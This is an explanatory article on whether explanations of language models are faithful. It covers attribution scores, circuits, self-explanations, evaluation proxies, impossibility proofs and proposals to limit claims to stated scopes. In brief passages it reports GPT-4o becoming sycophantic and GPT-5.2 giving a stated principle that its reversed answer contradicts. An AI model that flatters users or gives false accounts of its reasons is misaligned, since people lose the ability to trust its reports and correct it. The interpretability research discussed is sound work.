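# Faithfulness of explanations of language models, and whether to limit what is claimed for them

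## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Interpretability is the study of why machine-learning models give the outputs they do. Applied to language models, its methods produce explanations, meaning any claims about why a model gave a particular output. An explanation can be a set of scores for the words that mattered, a description of some internal mechanism, or a few sentences from the model itself. It is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the computation behind the output.

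Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. United States law requires lenders that reject an applicant to state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. If a model made the decision and the explanation is unfaithful, the applicant may try to fix the wrong thing, and the lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal that was based on a protected characteristic.

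Researchers have published many cases in which well-known methods gave unfaithful explanations. Some readers conclude that the methods deserve no trust at all, while others would keep using them within stated limits. To weigh these positions, readers need to know what the explanations look like and how researchers test them.

### A function too large to read

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. A model that labels film reviews works the same way but has fewer outputs. Given a review x, it might return p(positive) = 0.90. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, could in principle redo the whole calculation by hand.

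A complete record of the computation would still not explain it. Nobody wrote the weights with a purpose in mind. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as spread over billions of computations for every word, and inscrutable to its developers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that individual neurons tend to activate in patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger and tidier one by using each part for several purposes.

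Models trained to have very few nonzero weights are a small exception. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further with models of this type by giving single weights short descriptions of when each should be active, then testing the descriptions on new data. But such models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. An explanation of the models people actually use has to leave out nearly everything, so it may leave out something important.

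### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input word by its importance to the output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the main versions on the review "This movie is great. I love it." The most direct is to mask "great" and see how far the probability of "positive" falls. LIME, a widely used method, does this with many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. Gradient methods instead compute how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, which can differ from how much the word contributed. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient for feature i is wᵢ, but the feature adds wᵢxᵢ to the total, which can be large even when wᵢ is small. Many people have also read attention weights as importance scores. At each layer of a transformer,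 the standard design for language models, these weights determine the new representation of a token as a weighted average over the tokens in view. In the classifier that Lyu and colleagues show, "great" and "love" get the highest weights among the ordinary words. By the later layers, however, every position already holds information mixed in from its neighbours, so a large weight on the position of "great" need not mean a large weight on the word itself.

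Some explanations are readings of a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as hard for people to decode. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses them as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. However, activations can contain information that plays no part in the answer. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded tense and number even though the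 task made both irrelevant to the label. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore want researchers to remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected before they call a reading an explanation.

A circuit is a small part of the network said to carry out a particular task. Gao and colleagues describe an unusually complete one, which closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Early in their model, one channel becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first channel to locate the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and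 9 connections. The researchers tested it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they deleted only the circuit. Hu and colleagues stress that ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and that other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) extends work on circuits to a commercial model, tracing mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

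A self-explanation is a model's own written account of why it answered as it did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, formally distinguishes two orders in which a model can produce one. The model may produce the answer from the input and then an explanation from both the input and the answer, in which case the explanation comes too late to influence the answer. Or it may write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought) and produce the answer from the input and that reasoning. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may still be a rationalisation of an answer that other factors had already settled. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, so that the decision being explained differs from the one the user wanted to understand.

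### Convincing is not the same as correct

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful, and Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers instead asked people which words they would use to judge the review, and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, those people would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

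An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users accept the answer when they see sensible words highlighted and check it when they see commas, so they do better with the system than without it. But each highlight implies that a token strongly influenced the model's answer, when the system picked that token at random. The highlights help users judge whether the answer is right, but don't explain why the model gave it.

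The case is invented, but the same problem affects any study that scores explanations by how well people perform with them, since even a weak link between how good an explanation looks and whether the answer is correct would raise performance. Implausibility doesn't reliably show that an explanation is unfaithful either. If the highlights on a film review fall on "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the model relies on some accident of its training data, and nobody can tell which by looking at the highlights.

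Measurements support this. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on judging how one sentence bears on another. It measured how much each explanation overlapped with the words human annotators had marked, and how well the explanation scored on a faithfulness test. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation (under roughly 0.14), but not a strong one.

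### Testing without an answer key

Inspecting an explanation may not show whether it is faithful, and nobody knows a trained language model's true reasons, so the explanation cannot be graded against them either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a human judge who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. The correct answers to the task cannot serve as the standard, because a good method should also explain the model's mistakes.

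So researchers test an explanation by changing the input or the network and checking whether the results are what an accurate explanation would predict. Each check is a proxy for faithfulness and has its own assumptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions as the general requirement. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions produce. Most tests in use check something like agreement and rely on validity without checking it.

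For highlighted words the two standard proxies come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. With p(x) for the probability the model gives its original answer on the full text x, they are:

- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the highlighted words)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(highlighted words alone)

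High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence in its answer fell when the highlighted words were removed. A negative value means its confidence rose. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, and a value near zero means the model was about as confident with only the highlighted words as with the full text.

In an invented example, a model rates the review "The film is not bad and the ending is lovely" positive with p(x) = 0.90. The table works through four possible highlights.

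| Highlight | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| not | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| not, bad, lovely | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

"Lovely" is enough for a positive answer on its own, but the model can also reach that answer without it, because "not bad" still counts in the film's favour. Deleting "not" leaves a description of a bad film with a lovely ending, but the word on its own contains nothing positive. "Not" therefore ranks first of the four on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency. The three-word highlight has a lower comprehensiveness than "not" by itself because deleting it also removes "bad", which is evidence *against* a positive answer.

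The disagreement over "not" and "lovely" is not a measurement error, though some disagreements between tests may well be. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the word scores are added up to predict how much a given change in the input will change the output. They argue that the measures conflict because a highlight is ambiguous. It might mean that the answer depends on the highlighted words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it. Whether a highlight is faithful has no definite answer until someone specifies which meaning is intended.

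Many methods give scores instead of highlights, so DeYoung and colleagues keep only the top-scoring words. They keep either as many as human annotators typically mark or a series of fixed shares from 1% to 50%, averaging the results over those shares. On film reviews, with the averaged version, LIME did better than attention weights on both faithfulness measures. Its comprehensiveness was 0.187 against 0.129 for attention (higher is better), and its sufficiency was 0.093 against 0.097 (lower is better). Random scores reached 0.058 and 0.330. Attention nonetheless agreed much better with the words people had marked (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores), so a reader choosing by eye would have picked it over LIME.

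The random scores are needed because raw scores can make an explanation look better than it is. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates positive at 0.78. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the figure is 0.72, which gives a sufficiency of 0.06 and looks excellent. But the model already gives 0.50 to an empty text. The full review adds only 0.28 to that, of which the two words preserve 0.22, or 79%. Basu and Chakraborty then compare the highlight with 50 random ones of the same size. In their illustration it beats 46 of them, which is much better evidence than the 0.06. This comparison still relies on deleting words, which leaves broken text unlike most of the model's training data.

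### What a counter-example refutes

Calling an explanation method faithful without qualification means claiming that its explanations are faithful for every model and every input. A single counter-example, meaning a model or an input for which the method's explanation is unfaithful, refutes this claim. No number of successes can prove it, because there are always more inputs to try and because the tests check only necessary conditions. As Lyu and colleagues observe, an explanation can pass every test and still be wrong. This asymmetry is part of why Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing.

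A counter-example also shows that a method is unfaithful only if the test behind it is valid. Some researchers have argued that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose outputs are identical on every input. This assumes that identical outputs imply identical reasoning. Lyu and colleagues reject that assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list, yet we would want a different explanation of how each one works.

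People sometimes conclude too much from a sound counter-example. It shows that an explanation method fails somewhere, and any model and input on which it fails are enough to show this, even if a researcher built or searched for the input for that purpose. Showing that an explanation is wrong for a particular model and input requires evidence about that model and input. A wrong explanation in one case implies that the method fails somewhere, but the reverse doesn't hold.

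*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of the second sort. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model answered that the car should continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model answered that the car should swerve, so the stated principle cannot have been the only reason for the first answer. They asked each question only once, so chance variation could account for some of the reversal, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. The swap is strong evidence about that explanation, and it shows that GPT-5.2's self-explanations are not always faithful. To find out whether the same model's explanation of a medical prediction, for example,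 is faithful, someone would have to change the patient's details and see what the model answers.

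## The argument from counter-examples and the proposal to limit the claim

Most published counter-examples rest on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use by 2020 and identified three such assumptions behind them, without claiming that the assumptions are true. Researchers can use each one to show that a method is unfaithful, but the resulting counter-example is only as sound as the assumption.

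### Three assumptions

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues rejected it with their example of sorting algorithms. To use the assumption against an explanation method, a researcher trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs but yield different explanations, a technique that featured in a long dispute over attention weights. The assumption also allows a simpler test of methods such as LIME, whose explanations are small models that make predictions. If the small model's prediction differs from the large one's, the explanation is unfaithful. Researchers call the share of inputs on which the two agree *fidelity*.

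A toy network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a counter-example to the assumption. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node leaves every output unchanged, because the other still carries the input. The original network and the two reduced versions therefore have identical outputs, but one uses both nodes, one only A, and one only B, so a method would be right to explain them differently.

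The assumption does hold for some explanations, such as those that only describe how the output would change if the input changed. Two models that agree on every possible input, including altered ones, must also agree on how their outputs would change, so a method that gives them conflicting explanations is wrong about at least one. In practice, a model trained to imitate another on ordinary text may behave differently from it once someone deletes a word, so the correct explanations of the two may differ.

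According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers therefore change an input slightly and look for cases where the decision stays the same but the explanation doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is hard to do with text, since nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The assumption is also false for any model with thresholds. A lender's model might refuse everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income and everyone who earns under £20,000. It would refuse one applicant with debts of 41% and earnings of £20,100, and another with debts of 39% and earnings of £19,900. The two applicants are almost identical and get the same decision, but a faithful method has to attribute the refusal to debt in one case and income in the other.

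The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies tests that delete the highest-scoring words and check whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly decline to endorse this assumption, and the invented review from earlier, "The film is not bad and the ending is lovely", shows why. The model rates it positive with probability 0.90. Deleting "not" lowers that by 0.55, deleting "lovely" lowers it by 0.20, and deleting "not", "bad" and "lovely" together lowers it by 0.40. If contributions added up, "bad" would contribute 0.40 − 0.55 − 0.20 = −0.35. Deleting "bad" alone would then raise the probability from 0.90 to 1.25, which is impossible. No list of independent word scores can therefore predict the effects of all four deletions correctly, whichever method produced it.

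So none of the three assumptions is true in general, and some published counter-examples may show only that an assumption failed. Other counter-examples don't depend on these assumptions, such as GPT-5.2's reversal on the car dilemma and the cases in which methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Does lost information guarantee failure?

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep collecting counter-examples, because they expect every method to fail the test. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. A model can perform more computations than there are available explanations, so by the pigeonhole principle some different computations must share an explanation. They conclude that there must be inputs on which the explanation and the reasoning diverge.

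But when different computations share an explanation, it can be true of all of them. For example, "the model closed the string with the type of quotation mark that opened it" describes the circuit that Gao and colleagues found. That sentence explains the model's behaviour on countless strings, though the internal numbers differ each time. It leaves out nearly everything about each computation, but that would make it false only if someone had offered it as a complete account.

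The argument works better against explanations that imply an answer to every question of a given kind. Word scores do this when people add them up to predict the effect of deleting words. A 20-word review allows more than a million different deletions, all predicted from only 20 scores. The scores could still be exactly right if the model were additive. Because losing information doesn't guarantee an error, the formal impossibility results have to specify a type of explanation and a class of models.

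An explanation can be accurate but too incomplete to be useful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. The map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map for why it might show a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly mark the parts that influenced the classifier, but neither shows how the classifier used them.

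The argument also doesn't establish how often a method fails. A counter-example could come from a method that fails on one input in ten or on one in ten billion. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept this, since they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and where, instead of asking whether it is faithful. They want criteria for deciding when a method is faithful enough to use.

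### The case for giving up on explanations

Rudin starts from a similar premise but reaches the much harsher conclusion that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model completely would make the model unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, and so can't trust the model either. For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, Rudin would use only models that are themselves interpretable.

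Rudin defines an "explanation" as a second model built to replicate most of the behaviour of the first. The opening step is correct on that definition, but it doesn't apply to a circuit or to a single statement about one decision. The 90% step has a different flaw, because it assumes that an explanation that matches the model's predictions also gives the right reasons for them. In Rudin's best example, models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, and not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could predict "will be arrested because they are black" and match the original's outputs fairly well while giving a false reason almost every time. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model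 that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on it too.

Agreement could therefore be 90% while far fewer than 90% of the reasons are correct, which is a further problem for methods that researchers have validated only by agreement. It also weakens the model assumption, because here two models produce similar outputs for quite different reasons.

The remaining point in the 90% argument, that nobody knows which explanations are wrong, is serious. A defendant gains little from learning that the reasons are right for nine defendants out of ten. But if someone can check the explanation in that defendant's own case, errors in other cases matter much less.

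Rudin has good evidence for the remedy in some applications. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the model helped the team find problems in their data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The rule would probably exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions.

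Unlike text, the data in these examples come in tables where each column already has a meaning. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for neural networks in tasks such as translation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, add that most companies lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models. To compete, these companies have to use ready-made language models, because the interpretable models they could build are too basic.

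Models described as interpretable may also be partly opaque. Madsen and colleagues discuss a design that answers questions through a readable series of steps, such as finding the relevant items, filtering them and taking the largest number. Each step is a separate neural network, and there is little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. *No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining, and states that no rigorous definition of an interpretable model exists. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat built-in interpretability as a claim to be tested like any other, and they point out that many people once thought attention had it. A list of three rules would easily pass such a test. For a model that can summarise a contract, choosing a different design only changes which explanation needs testing.

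A broader claim is that interpretability cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes two versions. One is that quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will always be uninterpretable. The other is that faithful explanations become more complicated as the systems do, until the explanations are useless. Potts replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

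The comparison is fair with respect to access. A researcher can stop a network at any point, change one number and run the same input again, which is more control than biologists usually have. But people designed the training process, not the resulting weights, and being able to test any explanation doesn't guarantee that a short, true one exists. Potts treats the sceptical position as a call to find better methods, and offers optimism more than a refutation. Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through further training and changes to its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or an activation to do either. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on adversarial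 testing of behaviour and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

The worry about ever more complicated explanations applies mainly to a complete account of a model. Even if no complete account is readable, the reason for one of the model's answers might still be short. This possibility makes a limited claim worth considering.

### False models that are still useful

People rely on many scientific models that are false. In reply to Rudin, Fleisher gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as though its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but the law still gives people some understanding of how gases behave. Fleisher argues that LIME's simple linear models can do the same for a neural network, because their inaccuracies make a complicated system simple enough to follow and draw attention to one pattern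 in it.

Physicists, though, know where the gas law stops working, and at high pressure they switch to another equation. Explanation methods seldom come with such limits, and without them a user can't tell a helpful simplification from a misleading one. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a misleading one from outside AI. A Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution which, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

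Sullivan suggests three rules for telling the two kinds of simplification apart. The "map" rule requires the explanation model to give the same output as the original on every input. The "elimination" rule takes one decision, removes all the features classed as irrelevant in the explanation, and requires the decision to stay the same. The third rule, "prob", requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold.

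LIME and SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input's features, both fail the map rule. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination directly, but thought LIME and SHAP unlikely to satisfy it reliably because people can easily manipulate them. Sullivan also observes that different users need different rules. A developer debugging a model may be content with explanations that are usually right, while someone the model has turned down will want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

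### Natural inputs, particular tasks and models, targeted examples

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to limit claims of faithfulness by model and task, and by region of the input space. They allow a region to be as small as a single input, but a claim about one input needs different evidence from a claim about a population of inputs, so it helps to treat the single input as a third limit.

A claim limited to natural inputs covers inputs like those the model receives in training or use. It excludes text damaged by deleting words or found by adversarial search. The claim is definite only if it specifies a source, such as the reviews posted on a particular site last year, because training data and users' requests may differ and both change over time. This limit is hard to keep to because "this word mattered" usually means that the model would have answered differently without the word, and the text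 without the word may be quite unnatural. The explanation of a natural input can therefore depend on how the model responds to an artificial one.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise the possibility of limiting a claim of faithfulness to particular tasks and models. A method could then be called faithful for the sentiment of film reviews, for example, but not for some kind of question answering. Madsen and colleagues cite later studies in which the faithfulness of word scores did depend on both the task and the model, and Sun reports that conclusions about faithfulness vary in the same way. Under this limit, neither success nor failure on one model settles whether the method is faithful for another. When a developer retrains a model, the earlier evidence strictly applies only to the old version, which people no longer use.

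A claim about targeted examples covers a single input, or a small chosen set, whose explanations someone has checked individually. It can be true even if the explanation method fails on most other inputs. But every new input needs its own check, as Sullivan notes of the elimination rule. A wrong explanation can also pass a check, so one test on one input may not be enough.

Researchers don't always state limits like these. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) took 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally and compared their wording with the evidence for them. They judged that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A common pattern was to generalise a finding from one distribution of inputs to others. This was a pilot study, and it measured a claim's strength by verbs such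 as "encodes", which may sometimes be just a convention in the field.

The same paper gives the example of researchers who find that changing certain activations makes a model refuse more requests. Joshi and colleagues would let the researchers say that this change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they had found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

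### Stating a limited claim formally

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supplies a framework for making such claims exact. (The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in the brain scan of a dead fish.) It starts from a model and a distribution of inputs, together written C, and asks researchers to specify three more things:

- μ, a distribution of questions about the model, such as what it would output if someone changed a given word or activation
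- E, the class of allowed explanations, such as lists of word scores or circuits
- D, a measure of the error between the true answer to a question and the answer that the explanation implies

The expected error of an explanation e in the class E is then

L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

where q(C) is the true answer to question q, S_e(q) is the answer that e implies, and the E on the right stands for the average over questions drawn from μ. A limited claim of faithfulness says that, for a stated model, input distribution, μ and D, this error is no larger than some stated amount. If D is 1 whenever the answer misses by more than a set tolerance and 0 otherwise, L_μ(e) is simply the failure rate. For a method that produces new scores for each input, the whole method can play the part of e, with the input included in the question.

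The film review shows that an explanation's error depends on μ. If the questions are all about deleting one word, a list that gives each word the drop its deletion causes has no error. Once μ includes deletions of several words, the same list is wrong about removing "not", "bad" and "lovely" together.

A narrow claim is easier to satisfy, but more explanations will satisfy it. If the only question about the toy network with nodes A and B is what it outputs when nobody interferes with it, the explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all give the right answer. But if someone forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while "only B matters" implies 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves the correct explanation, "both matter". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if some allowed explanation answers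 every question exactly, removing questions can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones exactly. Researchers who study only undisturbed runs may therefore predict the outputs very well and still have the wrong mechanism.

The framework also does not stop researchers from choosing questions that suit a favourite explanation; it only requires them to report the choice. Setting the scope before seeing the results would be a better safeguard, since otherwise researchers could exclude each failure as out of scope after finding it.

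### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a team states the scope of its claim, draws 300 inputs from that scope at random, checks the explanation of each one and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for r = 1% and lower for higher rates. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

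| Random inputs checked, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |

One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit also assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only half, the team can rule out only rates above about 2%.

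Whether 10,000 failures in a million are acceptable depends on the use and on whom they affect. The failures may not be spread evenly. If a method fails for every member of a group that makes up one in 200 of the inputs, a random sample of 300 will miss the group about 22% of the time. A lender with this problem could report a test with no failures while giving everyone in the group a false reason for refusal.

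The calculation also depends on the inputs being chosen at random. An adversary who wants a misleading explanation will search for an input that produces one, and may find it even if the failure rate is one in a million. Ruling this out takes a worst-case guarantee, which random sampling can't provide.

Researchers looking for a good illustration choose their inputs too, though with better intentions. Suppose that 1% of a method's explanations are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones look surprising enough to publish, compared with one in 200 of the correct ones. Then 100,000 explanations will include 500 that are surprising and wrong, and 495 that are surprising and correct. A published example therefore has about a one-half chance of being wrong, and a reader who knows only that the method is 99% reliable will trust it far too much.

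## Mathematical proofs that explanations can fail

Since Jacovi and Goldberg made their argument from lost information, other researchers have proved that particular types of explanation can fail for particular classes of model. The assumptions in these proofs matter as much as the conclusions, because a limited claim may still be justified where an assumption doesn't hold.

### Scores that add up

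Feature attribution methods such as SHAP compare the input with a baseline, which may be one blank input or a whole distribution, such as the training data. Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, follows a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score for feature j is

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(b + α(x − b)) dα

People often prefer these two methods because they have two mathematical properties. A method is *complete* if its scores Φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output over the baseline distribution μ:

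Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such models, the two properties together require feature j's score to be f_j(x_j) minus the baseline average of f_j, regardless of whether f_j is rising or falling at x_j.

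*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the model behaves near the input, such as a loan applicant asking whether a slightly higher income would help. Four functions of a single feature are enough to show the problem, with a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2.

| Function | Output at 0 | at 1.5 | at 2 | at 2.5 | Score at x = 2 |
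|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: x/2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Falling: x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flat: x up to 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dipping: a straight line from 1 to 0.75, then x/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

The rising and falling functions both score 1, although they behave in opposite ways near the input. The flat one also scores 1, although small changes to x don't affect its output. The dipping function is identical to the rising one near the input, yet it scores 0. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival if its Shapley value (the score SHAP computes) was close to zero. That inference isn't valid in general.

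Suppose a user knows that a model either rises or falls near the input and has to decide which from the score alone. A decision rule is then a function h that turns the score into a probability of answering "falls". Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models in the class that do fall, and its *specificity* is its lowest probability of answering "rises" over all those that rise. For every complete and linear method, and every rule h,

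specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the score and answers "falls" with probability τ already reaches a sum of 1, since (1 − τ) + τ = 1. Using the scores is therefore not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The proof needs only one pair of models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. The rising and falling functions both score 1, so the rule outputs "falls" with the same probability, h(1), for both. Its sensitivity is at most h(1) and its specificity at most 1 − h(1), so the two sum to at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a pair for any two local behaviours by keeping each function unchanged near the input and tilting it further away, where the baseline has some weight, until the baseline average produces the score they want.

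This construction assumes that features vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must also be rich enough to include functions that continue in straight lines outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this last condition. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings, with a proof that a computer has checked in the language Lean: when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" there describes a ranking, not scores that add up.)

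Words don't vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, and a position in a sentence can hold any of thousands of words. A score for "great" with a blank as its baseline compares "great" with the blank, and may not show what would happen if "good" replaced "great". The proof doesn't cover the effect of deleting one word when the baseline is the same text without that word. In that case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give every other word a score of zero, so by completeness the deleted word's score equals the effect of deleting it.

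The plain gradient, which ignores the baseline, can also avoid the result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not, provided the changes considered are small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still can't guarantee better than guessing at this task.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a large class, so the paper also calculates an average failure rate for the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. It compares the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. The slope is positive when a > 1/n. The score is positive only when a > 1/(1 − m), where m, the baseline average of Xⁿ, lies between ½ and 1. The signs disagree whenever a falls between these thresholds, which happens at least 28% of the time. However, this result relies on the unstated assumption that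 the baseline values of x average zero, and the failure rate depends heavily on the baseline even for these simple functions. If n = 2 and every baseline value is 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

The experiments give some idea of how often explanations fail in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five of tables, three of images, none of text). They used each method's scores on 20 test inputs to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

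Their advice is to fix the question first and then query the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. If the effect reaches ε at some point, there must also be some effect in a stretch around that point, so random queries will eventually land there. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and that, after n queries, detects a real effect with probability

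1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

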